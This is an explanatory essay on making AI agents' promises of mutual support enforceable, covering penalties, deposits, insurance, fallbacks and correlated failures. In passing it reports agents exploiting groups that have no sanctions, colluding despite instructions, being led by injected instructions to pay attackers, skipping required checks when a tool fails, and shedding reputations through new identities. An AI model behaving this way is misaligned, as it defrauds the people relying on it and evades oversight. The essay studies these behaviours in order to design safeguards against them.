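An agent can probably respond more easily to a payment written into its contract than to a punishment that others might impose later, because it can account for the payment before it acts and doesn't need to remember past punishments. But software that only blocks actions, like the Airlock, can't make a standby finish a difficult job.

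Agents may also avoid groups that punish. In an experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models chose in each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. According to *PAVE* (2026), models trained to reason step by step systematically chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. A marketplace with strict penalties could similarly lose its most calculating providers to a lenient competitor. The stricter marketplace might be better off without them, as long as relying agents know which marketplace they are using.

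The organization that imposes penalties can abuse them. In another study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, one of three organizations in the town ran the central record and cheated. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents, but upheld all 55 false complaints it made against innocent agents. Nobody proposed removing its agents, although the rules allowed it. On the Western Power Pool's ladder, another failed quarter at level 4 triggers the vote on removal, so no member has to propose it. Groups of agents should probably also make the removal vote automatic after repeated failures.

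### A new name for the same agent

A utility can't easily abandon its power stations and return next month under another name. An AI agent can. Let R be what it costs an agent to start again with a new identity, including any benefits it misses as a newcomer. If the agent can also leave its fines behind, getting caught can never cost it more than R, so the performance condition becomes

cost of helping ≤ chance of detection × the smaller of R and (penalty + value of membership)

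If a new identity costs 5, the agent can lose at most 2.50 on average, however large the official penalty. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) similarly concludes that reputation may fail to discipline agents that can reset their identity cheaply.

A group could make newcomers wait for full benefits. With a cost of helping of 100 and a detection rate of 50%, R would have to be at least 200. If membership is worth 10 a month, newcomers would have to go without benefits for twenty months, and few honest ones would accept that. By contrast, when the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested could see their partners' records, they cooperated more with partners that had no record than with partners that had cooperated in the previous round. In a market of such models, an agent might do better to discard its identity even if its record is good.

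Fake reviews are another way to escape a bad reputation. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where agents can rate one another, and registries that follow it have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders and that ratings were widely manipulated through fake identities. According to *AgentValve* (2026), submitting a review costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on another blockchain, BNB Chain. A thousand false recommendations would cost about $55 on Ethereum or $4 on BNB Chain, while the online shop could lose $10,000 by relying on them. Registries could accept ratings only from agents that can prove they did business with the agent they are rating, and limit the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds.

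If an owner runs ten copies of a standby agent under ten names and one breaks a promise, expelling that copy removes only a tenth of the owner's business. The other nine would probably have done the same in the same situation, so the group should treat the failure as evidence against all ten.

An owner can also replace the model behind a trusted name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code. A certificate like Zhou's could reveal the change. The group could then keep the owner's record of paying its debts but start a new record of the agent's competence.

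This suggests that the owner should bear the penalty. The owner chooses the model, writes the instructions, and keeps the profit from a broken promise. It may also still be in business long after the agent is gone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that tying agents to identifiable people or companies could let existing laws apply to dealings between agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, also discusses binding each agent's identity to a human principal. This is easier among companies that have agreed on common rules than on the open internet, where no authority governs everyone.

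The owner should pay the relying agent even when a model supplier or toolmaker caused the failure, and then recover the money from that company if their contract allows. Otherwise, a shop that relied on the commitment would have to investigate the provider's whole supply chain before it received any money. An owner can still avoid paying by operating through a company with no assets, so the group may need to hold money in advance.

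### Enforceable threats and cartels

The same tools can enforce harmful promises. Suppose three computing pools agree to keep their prices high, and one could gain 100 by undercutting the others. If the others would notice half the time and staying in the cartel is worth 80, that pool will undercut them and the cartel will probably collapse. An enforceable penalty of 120 would hold the cartel together at the customers' expense. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite agents that colluded even after being told not to.

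Threats also become more credible. Suppose an agent threatens to overwhelm a shop's website unless the shop pays. If the shop refuses, attacking would cost the agent money and earn it nothing, so the shop may reasonably doubt the threat. But if the agent has signed a contract under which it loses 1,000 unless it attacks, the shop has much less reason to doubt it.

Whoever enforces agents' contracts should therefore refuse to enforce any that reward harm to outsiders or fix prices. Some will be hard to judge. Pools that back each other up need to know how much spare capacity the others have, but a cartel could use the same figures to detect a member that was secretly selling more. An enforcer that sees only one contract at a time could also miss a cartel if the pools had split its terms across several harmless-looking agreements.

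## Deposits and insurance against broken promises

A fine is worth only what the group can collect, so a group can ask a provider for a deposit before it makes a promise, or require it to find an insurer that will pay if it fails. This money can deter the provider from breaking its promise and compensate the agent that relied on it, but it doesn't always do both. Suppose a pool of processors doesn't supply the forty processors it promised an online shop. If the pool pays a fine into the group's funds, the shop gets nothing. If the shop has its own insurance, it gets its money back, but the pool loses nothing. If the pool's deposit goes to the shop, it both deters the pool and compensates the shop, but the shop still doesn't get its processors, just as in the other two cases.

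Compensation also lowers how reliable the pool must be before the shop should depend on it. In the earlier example, a failure without help cost the shop $10,000, and giving up its $20-a-night backup was worthwhile only if help came more than 80% of the time. If the shop receives $5,000 whenever help doesn't come, that threshold falls to 60%. If it receives more than $8,000, relying on the pool is cheaper on average than keeping the backup, even if the pool never helps. The shop then has less financial reason to choose a reliable pool, although its customers still find the website down whenever help doesn't come.

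Few relying agents can count on such payments today. OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms, both from 2025, cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Some large insurers, including AIG and W.R. Berkley, are moving to exclude AI losses from their ordinary business policies, and specialist policies are still scarce (Afroze, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that insurers have largely not priced their existing exposure to AI agents. It argues that policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also finds that nobody has clearly assigned or priced the losses that agents cause.

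### From a promise to a payout

A provider can offer compensation without an insurer by setting aside its own money. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. They call it insurance, but it works more like a deposit because the provider puts up the money and no one pools the risk. Their example is an email assistant that may write only to addresses on a list.

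1. **Registration.** The provider registers the rule, the list and a payout, for example 0.1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It deposits a reserve of at least one payout in escrow, which means that a third party holds the money until a stated condition is met. Here the third party is a program on a blockchain. The program also stores hashes of the rule and the list, so the provider can't change them later.
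2. **Recording.** Software attached to the agent logs every tool call and permission. After each entry, it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user. The log itself stays with the provider, but the software also puts hashes on the blockchain, by default after ten new entries or thirty seconds.
3. **Challenge.** A user who thinks the agent broke the rule files a claim and posts a bond. The escrow program sets aside one payout from the reserve.
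4. **Ruling.** The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes and runs the rule on it. A provider that sends nothing, or sends an altered log, loses.
5. **Payment.** If the verifier finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the payout returns to the reserve and the provider keeps the bond.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues filed 16 test challenges on Base, a public network built on Ethereum, and 15 were decided correctly. The provider wrongly won the other because it had deleted the record of a forbidden action before any hash of it reached the blockchain, and the user presented no signed hash. The same kind of claim succeeded when the user presented one. Filing a challenge cost about half a cent, and the ruling cost about a fifth of a cent.

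Detecting a violation is harder than compensating for it. Across three benchmarks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any, and raised false alarms in 6.7% of 298 clean runs. It caught violations in 93% of the runs where hidden instructions had tricked an agent into actions such as sending money to an attacker, but in only 18% of the customer-service runs that contained them. The customer-service rate was low largely because customers gave permission in ordinary conversation, which the rules couldn't check. With an added tool that recorded each approval separately, the system caught 60% of the customer-service cases and 79.8% overall, with false alarms at 7.4%.

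The detection rate also affects deterrence. A $5,000 payout costs a dishonest provider $900 on average if the detection rate is 18%, and $3,000 if it is 60%.

The tested rules mostly forbid actions or set conditions on them, whereas a promise of support requires an action. A user can challenge only a session that the provider has opened, and a standby agent that never starts may never open one. The two sides would so have to open the session when they make the promise and log the request for help when it comes. A missing log would then count against the provider. The system also relies on the provider to attach the recording software correctly to every tool, so it can't detect a provider that deliberately leaves a tool unrecorded.

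### Three other designs

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a standard for whole transactions. The customer's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. If the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, as in a currency exchange, the customer can also buy insurance. An underwriter, the party that prices and takes on the risk, charges a premium and may require the provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits if it fails. In one example, an agent charges $2 to exchange $10, the insurance costs 20 cents, and the provider posts $1 in collateral.

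The standard protects money the customer hands over, but a relying agent's main loss is usually the protection it gave up. If the pool never delivers, the shop gets its fee back but nothing towards its $10,000 loss, unless the underwriter agreed to cover that too.

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions to see whether an underwriter could stay in business. With premiums equal to its expected losses, 44.6% of customers bought cover and average customer losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended 1,412 units in debt. Adding a 10% margin to premiums kept it solvent. With a 100% margin, only 12.6% bought cover and losses fell by 24%. High take-up is a poor sign that cover is sound. When the underwriter missed all the real risk, cover looked cheap and 82% bought it, but the underwriter ended 67,483 units in debt. The simulation still counts those customers as fully repaid, although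 a real underwriter would have run out of money.

In *Insured Agents* (2025), Hu and Chen propose that an insurer put up the deposit in exchange for premiums and access to the agent's private logs. A harmed user claims from the insurer first. If the insurer refuses, the user can post a further bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier decides. Their model has separate conditions for compensation and deterrence:

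- the insurer's deposit must be at least as large as the user's loss;
- the agent's own deposit plus the value of its future business must exceed what it gains by misbehaving.

In Hu and Chen's model, the insurer's deposit doesn't affect whether the agent is deterred from breaking its promise. Suppose breaking the promise gains the agent $100, loses it future business worth $80, and costs the shop $10,000. The insurer must deposit $10,000 to repay the shop, but the agent only needs to deposit more than $20 to be deterred. If the agent deposits nothing, it still breaks its promise, even though the shop is fully protected. The model assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, and Hu and Chen leave moral hazard and simultaneous failures for later work.

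*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system that repairs damage before paying compensation. If an agent deletes too many records, Recourse restores what it can from a saved copy, then pays for the remaining loss up to a cap. It covers only harm that the parties can limit and measure in advance, so it excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations. A repair-first rule would suit takeovers, since a standby that has corrupted a database should usually help restore it before the parties discuss compensation.

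In simulations, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rules did equally well, so the benefit came from the payouts. The blockchain only adds protection against an escrow company that refuses to pay or loses the evidence.

| Design | What it covers | Who judges | If claims exceed the money |
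|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent insurance | A recorded breach of a rule that a program can check | An independent verifier | Claims wait in order of filing until someone adds funds |
| Agentic Risk Standard | A fee for failed work, and optionally money handed over in advance | An evaluator or arbiter | Each claim has a limit, but the underwriter may be insolvent |
| Insured Agents | Harm covered by the agent's policy | The insurer, then a verifier | The model assumes that this doesn't happen |
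| Recourse | Measurable loss left after repair | Anyone may dispute a clear claim, and an arbitrator decides unclear ones | Some losses go unpaid unless the operator arranges outside backing |

### Agents with little to lose

Lawyers call someone who can't pay for all the harm they cause "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as if it caused only $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up risky activities they should avoid. An agent that can lose only its deposit is in the same position.

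Let x be what a provider spends on care, r(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the most the provider can lose. The provider chooses x to minimise

x + r(x) × the smaller of y and h

whereas the best level of care for everyone together minimises x + r(x)h. The two differ whenever y is less than h.

Suppose a standby agent that takes over a transfer could destroy records worth $100,000, and its provider stands to lose only a $3,000 deposit. A $50 check would reduce the chance of this from 0.2% to 0.1%. The check is worth doing because it prevents $100 of harm on average. But it saves the provider only 0.1% of $3,000, or $3, so the provider skips it. The deposit would have to be $50,000 for the provider to recover the cost of the check.

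The parties could get more care from a smaller deposit by making the provider pay for a failure only if it skipped the check. A provider that makes the check then avoids its whole expected payment, 0.2% of the deposit, so a $25,000 deposit is enough. Shavell explains that negligence liability has this sharper effect in general. However, a careful provider that fails anyway pays nothing, so the relying agent gives up some compensation for better deterrence. The rule also requires an execution log that shows whether the provider made the check.

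Limited assets don't reduce every kind of care equally. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* shows that parties with limited assets can take too much care to prevent accidents, but not too much care to limit the damage. A standby with a small deposit might therefore test its software thoroughly but not make a backup copy, because others would bear most of the loss that a copy would prevent.

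Insurance is of limited help because judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The group may therefore have to make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this leads parties to take more care if the insurer can observe their level of care and adjust the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may be worse than none, because the provider no longer risks even its own small assets.

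Agents might be easier to observe than people, since an insurer could read every tool call. But an owner can replace an agent's model overnight, so the insurer would need to keep checking, and should end or reprice the policy when the model changes.

### One deposit behind ten promises

Suppose a computing pool has promised help to ten shops. It owes $5,000 to each shop it fails, and a single deposit of $10,000 backs all ten promises. One night it fails three shops, each of which loses $10,000. Together they claim $15,000. If the escrow program pays claims in the order they were filed, two shops get $5,000 each and the third gets nothing unless someone adds money. If the program divides the deposit equally, each shop gets $3,333. Either way, the shops bear $20,000 of their $30,000 loss.

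A failure in the pool's own data centre could break all ten promises at once. If each promise instead failed independently in 2% of months, three or more would fail in the same month about once in 96 years, and the deposit would look ample. A shop should ask what it would receive if many promises failed together. If it expects $3,333 instead of $5,000, the pool has to help at least 70% of the time, up from 60%, to be worth relying on.

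The shared deposit also deters less when the pool is in serious trouble. Suppose keeping each promise would cost the pool $2,000. Breaking one would save $2,000 but cost $5,000, so the pool does better to keep that promise. Breaking all ten would save $20,000 and cost only $10,000, because after two payouts the pool has no deposit left to lose on the other eight. Unless it values its future business at more than $10,000, it does better to break all ten.

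Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a shared deposit of ten times the maximum payout. It covered bursts of up to eight failures but fell short at sixteen. For larger bursts, they suggest ranking claims, dividing the money in proportion, or finding outside backing. Ranking claims by time of filing favours whoever has the fastest software, so paying equal claims equally seems fairer.

But equal division doesn't stop the pool from claiming its own deposit. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues warn that a provider could deliberately break promises in sessions it runs itself and drain the reserve before real users file claims. If the pool added seven false claims to the three real ones, equal division would give each shop $1,000 and return $7,000 to the pool. Anyone can see the reserve on the blockchain, so the pool would lose its reputation, but that may not matter to an owner who plans to start again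 under another name.

Some systems on Ethereum pledge one deposit to several services at once, a practice called restaking. According to *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024), this saves capital but can allow a chain of losses that wipes out all the deposits in the network. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that if attacks always cost at least 10% more than they earn, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all deposits can't grow into a loss of more than 1.1%. This result concerns chains of deliberate attacks and doesn't show that a shared deposit can repay ten shops at once.

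### Idle money and disputed claims

Backing all ten promises in full would take $50,000 instead of $10,000. If the pool could otherwise earn 5% a year on that $50,000, holding it would cost $2,500 a year, or $250 per shop, far less than the $7,300 a year that each shop would spend on its own backup. Because idle money costs less than idle machines, a group may be tempted to hold too much money and too few spare machines.

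A large deposit is a greater burden for small providers. An owner with $5,000 can't post $50,000, even if its agent is excellent. Shavell makes the same objection to minimum-asset rules, which exclude some people whose activity would do more good than harm. An insurer could post the deposit instead, but it would charge more for an agent with no record, and the smallest providers might not find an insurer. A group could let these providers make fewer or smaller promises until they have a record.

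Bonds discourage false claims, though not all of them. In the tests of verifiable agent insurance, a claim against a randomly chosen clean run would have succeeded about 6.7% of the time. With a payout of $5,000, a bond of about $360 makes such claims unprofitable on average. But the program that judges claims always gives the same ruling for the same log and rule, so a user who understands its mistakes can limit false claims to the cases it will get wrong. A high bond also deters honest users who are short of money.

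Payouts that exceed the loss create another temptation. If an outage on a quiet night costs the shop $2,000 but a failed rescue pays $5,000, the shop gains by calling for help when it knows the pool is down. It might even stop its own machines to collect the payout. Limiting the payout to the loss would prevent this, but someone would have to measure the loss.

Recourse uses receipts to measure losses and lets anyone dispute a doubtful claim. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated inflated claims that nobody challenged, losses rose about fivefold. Small inflated claims are the most likely to go unchallenged, because reading the evidence may cost more than a successful challenge earns.

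Vague promises cause disputes that no bond can settle. One rule in the benchmarks required an agent to read a document before sharing it outside the company. When a user named a file and asked the agent to share it, the agent did so without opening it. The system reported a violation, but the models that labelled the runs did not. For a takeover, the parties could attach payouts to facts such as whether the standby started within fifteen minutes and whether the number of records matches. They could leave out whether the standby resolved conflicting addresses sensibly, or let an arbitrator decide that question and set a low cap on the payout.

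### What money can and cannot replace

Money can replace the promised support if the relying agent can buy the same thing elsewhere in time. This is often possible with processors, but the payout may arrive too late because the provider can take three days to send its log. The shop therefore needs cash or credit to rent other machines that night, and can use the payout to reimburse itself later. A fixed payout also buys less when many shops are looking for machines at once.

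Money can also make up for purely financial losses, such as lost sales, overtime and penalties for late delivery. The payout can arrive weeks later, as long as the business survives until then.

Compensation can't restore records that no longer exist anywhere, make leaked data private again, or supply power to a hospital during a blackout. Hua, Peng and colleagues also point to defamation and psychological harm, which have no agreed price. A deposit may still deter a provider from causing such harm, but an agent relying on that provider shouldn't give up its own protection in exchange for one. For example, a company with only one copy of its customer records should make a second before it gives a standby agent access to them, however large the agent's deposit.

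## What to do when promised support does not arrive

A commitment should specify what the requesting agent will do if support doesn't arrive, because the provider has to plan around that fallback too. Suppose an online shop's machines are down at two in the morning and the pool of processors that promised support hasn't responded. A payout later in the week won't get the website running, so the shop's agent needs a fallback for the next few minutes. If the agent gives up after eight minutes and rents machines elsewhere, a pool that responds after nine will set aside forty processors that the shop no longer needs. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires grid operators to settle this in advance by including a fallback mechanism in every process for activating reserves across borders.

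### When the central computer fails

The Western Power Pool's backup rules cover the loss of the group's central computer, or of a member's link to it, even during an emergency.

Suppose the member that lost 700 MW requested 500 MW at 14:00, and the computer stops responding at 14:30. A provider sending 111 MW notices that the countdown from the computer has stopped. It keeps delivering 111 MW and continues the countdown on its own timer. The countdown began at 110 minutes, so 80 remain, and the provider sets its delivery to zero at 15:50. The requester assumes that the providers will keep delivering for the full 110 minutes, so both sides know when the help will end without sending each other a message.

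The 110 minutes include 105 during which a member may rely on help and five to wind it down. The providers see one countdown for the whole group, and each new request restarts it. If another member had asked for help at 14:20, the providers would apparently keep delivering to both until 16:10, twenty minutes after the first member's help should have ended. Agents could avoid this by keeping a separate timer for each promise.

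Holding the delivery steady suits a fixed loss, because a member that needed 500 MW at 14:30 probably still needs about that much at 15:00. The European regulation instead requires the fallback to bring the exchange between areas to zero, or limit it to a level at which the operators can guarantee security. Some of those exchanges change continually, so an old value could soon do more harm than good. For agents, the right default depends on whether continuing without contact is dangerous. A pool that loses contact with the shop can safely leave forty processors running, but a standby that loses contact while writing to the shop's database should stop at the last completed record, because the shop may have restarted its own agent.

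When the computer is down, each member also has to estimate its own reserve obligation from the last data it knows to be valid, adjusting for changes it can see. The estimate should be close, because most of the obligation is based on last year's averages, but a member may miss a change elsewhere. In the earlier example, the member with a 10% share might keep holding 200 MW when it should hold 220 MW.

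New requests move to the telephone. The caller must state:

- that this is a request for shared reserve;
- who is asking;
- what event it has suffered, and when the event began;
- that it has committed its own reserve up to its full obligation;
- how much help it still needs.

The two members then agree on an amount, a start time and an end time. The requester has fifteen minutes to recover, and the reserve may take ten minutes to arrive, which leaves about five minutes for phone calls. The requester should try a neighbour first, to avoid problems on the lines in between.

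Requesting reserve by telephone also spreads the burden less evenly. The computer requested only 111 MW from the member that owes 400 MW. When called by phone, the same member must offer all its unused reserve, up to 400 MW or whatever the lines can carry. The requester may then need only one more call, but the first provider has nothing left for the next failure.

While the computer is down, it can't reassign the share of a provider that withdraws because of its own emergency, so the requester has to phone someone else. This rule doesn't cover a provider that sends too little without saying so. That shortfall appears in the provider's area control error. Generators across the whole grid cover the gap for a while as the frequency drops, but a shop has no similar temporary cover when its processors don't arrive.

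When the group's help runs out in a declared energy emergency, a member can still use its own reserve, but as a last resort it may have to disconnect customers to keep supply and demand in balance. The rules let operators count demand they can disconnect as reserve. Demand from customers who have agreed by contract to interruptions counts at any time, while all other demand counts only after the reliability coordinator has declared that cuts are imminent or under way. An operator that plans its cuts can choose whom to disconnect and for how long, but if it waits until the frequency has fallen too far, automatic systems will make the cuts instead.

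### Fallbacks for agents

Agents could copy much of this by setting a default that both sides know beforehand, letting help end without a message, keeping a slower channel that doesn't depend on the failed one, and deciding in advance the order in which to give things up.

The pool could reserve machines for the shop until six in the morning rather than indefinitely. If the shop's agent crashes and never cancels, the pool still gets them back at six. The agent should stop relying on them a few minutes earlier, because its clock may differ from the pool's and moving the shop to other machines takes time.

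A timeout should follow from the deadline. If the shop can tolerate twenty minutes offline and a second pool needs twelve to get it running, the agent must give up on the first pool after eight. Within those eight minutes it can repeat its request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common formula for the wait before each retry:

wait = the smaller of (2ᵏ × t₀ + a random amount between 0 and t₀) and a fixed maximum

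Here k is 0 for the first retry and rises by one with each later one. With t₀ at ten seconds, the waits before four retries add up to about three minutes. The random amount keeps many agents from retrying at the same moment.

An agent left to find another provider on its own may find a bad one. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and check its authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may find another scanner, or it may upload the file without an equivalent check. Either way the user gets the upload, so a test of the result alone would pass both. The commitment should therefore name a backup provider and state which checks the agent must never skip, even if that means not finishing the task.

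An ordinary program can handle most of the switching. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that reroutes around failed tools and consults a language model only when no route is left, for example when a customer wants a refund and every payment provider is down. The model then picks a lesser goal. The paper argues that nobody can program this choice in advance because it depends on the context. That may be true of unusual cases, but a shop can decide beforehand that taking orders matters more than sharp pictures. Its reduced mode would then keep the checkout running on ten processors and switch off everything else.

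When promised support does not arrive, an agent can ask a human to take over. The pool's staff don't work around the clock, but they answer an on-call number at any hour. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can exhaust human oversight faster than people can intervene. If an outage stops 200 agents and one engineer spends five minutes on each, the last agent waits almost seventeen hours. Each agent therefore needs a safe state in which it can wait and a fixed format for its handover message. The message should state what failed and when, what the agent has finished, what it is unsure about, and which decision it needs by what time.

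### Halfway through something irreversible

These fallbacks work well for processors, which are interchangeable and leave nothing half-done. A harder case is an agent paying 500 suppliers overnight. It pays 300, sends the 301st payment, and crashes before the bank replies. The standby that promised to take over doesn't respond, so a second standby takes its place.

| Fallback | What happens to the payment run |
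|---|---|
| Expiring reservation | Safe between payments, but an expiry during one leaves it in doubt |
| Timeout | Ends the wait without showing whether the supplier has the money |
| Second provider | May pay the supplier twice |
| Saved progress | Covers the first 300 payments, not the 301st |
| Reduced mode | Sends nothing more, or only urgent payments |
| Human takeover | Someone phones the bank and asks |

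The second standby can't conclude from a missing confirmation that the payment failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists several ways this conclusion can be wrong. The bank may have made the payment before the connection broke, or completed only part of it. Even if the standby checks the account, it may see an old balance.

A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label on each payment. If the bank guarantees to act only once on each key, the standby can resend payment 301 with the same key without risk of paying twice. The standby needs the first agent's keys to do this, so the saved progress must include them.

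Agents don't always use the keys properly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and a spare after a tool call timed out. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the spare as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made the right choice every time. The tasks were synthetic, but a payment shouldn't depend on how a field is labelled, and a few lines of ordinary code can reuse a key reliably. The paper counts a retry as justified only if a key protects it or there is proof that the action never happened. Without either, the standby should leave payment 301 alone and call a person.

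Undoing the run is rarely simple. The company can ask a supplier for a refund, but that is a new action, and the supplier may refuse. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such compensating actions can fail and may not reverse every consequence. Their order also matters, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out with the example of an agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. Undoing gets harder when several agents act at once, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), and that is likely if the first standby starts late. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

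An agent does better to hold back irreversible steps until everything else is ready. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases irreversible actions only once no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If the job fails first, the system drops those actions and reverses what it can. In tests with deliberate faults, it stopped irreversible actions from being released when they shouldn't be, as long as they had been correctly labelled as irreversible. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) similarly checks the whole sequence of actions before releasing any that can't be undone, which modestly increases delays and approvals.

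The payment agent could prepare and check all 500 payments, and send none until it has everything it needs to finish. A crash during preparation would only delay the payments. The agent could still crash while sending, so it also needs the keys. But it should never start an irreversible step that it can finish only if somebody else keeps a promise.

### How much protection to keep

A fallback usually needs some protection of the agent's own, such as the ten processors that keep the checkout running. The earlier comparison between the shop's backup and the pool's promise also works for each unit of such protection. If q is again the daily chance of need, L the loss without help and c the unit's daily cost, and f is the chance that support fails when the agent needs it (1 − p in the earlier notation), the unit is worth keeping if

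q × f × L > c

If q = 2%, f = 10% and L = $10,000, protection that prevents the whole loss is worth up to $20 a day, or up to $100 if f is 50%. Like p, f should be estimated for days when the agent needs help, because failure is often more likely then.

An agent can work out how much of the backup to keep by applying the rule to one unit at a time. Suppose the forty processors cost $20 a day, or $5 for each ten, and the $10,000 loss divides as follows.

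| Ten processors for | Loss without them | Worth per day if f = 10% | Worth per day if f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | $6,000 | $12.00 | $60 |
| Product pages | $3,000 | $6.00 | $30 |
| Search suggestions | $700 | $1.40 | $7 |
| Sharper pictures | $300 | $0.60 | $3 |

At 10%, the full backup only breaks even. But the first twenty processors are worth $18 a day and cost $10, so the shop should keep those and rely on the pool for the rest. At 50% it should keep thirty. The shop should also use the table to decide what to switch off, starting with the bottom row.

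The rule uses averages, so it isn't suitable for a loss that would close the business. It also depends heavily on f, which the shop may not know. Passing the 21 tests described earlier would show only that f is probably below 20% under similar conditions, and at 20% the full backup is worth up to $40 a day.

European regulators don't leave the matter to such estimates. Under Article 157 of the 2017 regulation, each block, an area run by one or more operators, must size its reserve to cover at least its dimensioning incident, the largest sudden loss it plans for. It may hold less if it shares reserves with other blocks. In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, two limits apply to this reduction:

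- it may not exceed the gap between the dimensioning incident and the reserve that would cover the block's shortages 99% of the time;
- it may never exceed 30% of the dimensioning incident.

Suppose a block's dimensioning incident is 1,000 MW. If the block needs 800 MW to cover its shortages 99% of the time, sharing can replace the other 200 MW. If it needs only 500 MW, the remaining 500 MW exceeds the 300 MW cap on sharing, so the block must still hold 700 MW. The block has to cover ordinary shortages with its own reserve, and can share only part of the reserve it keeps for rare ones.

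In the earlier example of three operators, Operator A could lose 900 MW but held only 300. Under the European cap, A would have to hold at least 630 MW, and B and C at least 420 MW each. With those minimums, the three would hold 1,470 MW instead of 900, so sharing would save 630 MW rather than 1,200. But if A lost 900 MW and B and C sent nothing, A would be 270 MW short instead of 600.

ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, still keeps the 30% limit in the amended text proposed in its *Recommendation No 01/2025* (2025). But the limit doesn't always rest on a study. *Approval by Regulatory Authorities of All Continental Europe TSOs' Proposal* (2019) accepted the same limit for sharing with grids outside continental Europe, although the operators had not yet carried out the security assessment that should have justified it. The regulators considered it good enough for the time being.

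They also approved a looser limit for reserve that another area holds exclusively for the buyer, in addition to the reserve that area holds for itself. An operator may obtain up to half its reserve this way. Agents could make the same distinction, and give up more of their own protection when a pool has reserved processors for them alone than when it has promised the same processors to four shops.

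With a 30% cap, the shop would keep 28 of its 40 processors. If f is 10%, that is eight more than it needs, at an extra cost of $4 a day. If f is 50%, the shop is two short of the 30 it needs. The 30% figure has no special significance for agents, but an agent under pressure to cut costs can't lower a fixed minimum by making an optimistic guess about f.

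## When one event creates the need and disables the support

A shop will usually underestimate f, the chance that support fails when the shop needs it, if the same event can stop both the shop and the pools that promised to help. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single event or shared component, such as a storm or a pipeline, that disables several providers at once. The resulting failures are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than independent failures would.

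### Three pools and one power cut

Suppose an online shop has promises from three pools of processors, and each pool is unavailable 10% of the time. If the pools fail independently, all three are down together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or less than nine hours a year.

Now suppose that 2 of those 10 percentage points come from regional power cuts that stop all three pools. In the other 98% of the time, each pool has to fail on its own 8.16% of the time to bring its total back to 10%. All three are then down

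0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ = 0.0205

or 2.05% of the time, which is about seven and a half days a year. Each pool is exactly as reliable as before, so a shop that checked them one by one would notice nothing. Even a comparison of two pools might not worry it. On the usual scale, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together, the correlation between any two of these pools is only 0.18.

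| Pools | All down, if independent | All down, with the shared power cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

A fourth pool in the same region would barely reduce the chance of a total failure, and no number of extra pools there could bring it below 2%. If failures were independent, a fourth pool would make a total failure ten times rarer. An equally unreliable fourth pool with a separate power supply would bring the chance down to about 0.2%.

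### Failure given need

These percentages are averages over all hours, but the shop needs help only when its own machines are down. Suppose half of those outages happen during the regional power cuts. Then all three pools are down about half the times the shop needs them, even though they are down together only 2.05% of the time overall.

The shop doesn't have to be especially fragile for this to happen. Its machines might fail on only 1% of nights, with half of those failures coming during power cuts, which affect 2% of nights. A power cut would then stop the shop only one time in four, and its owner might reasonably think it copes well with them.

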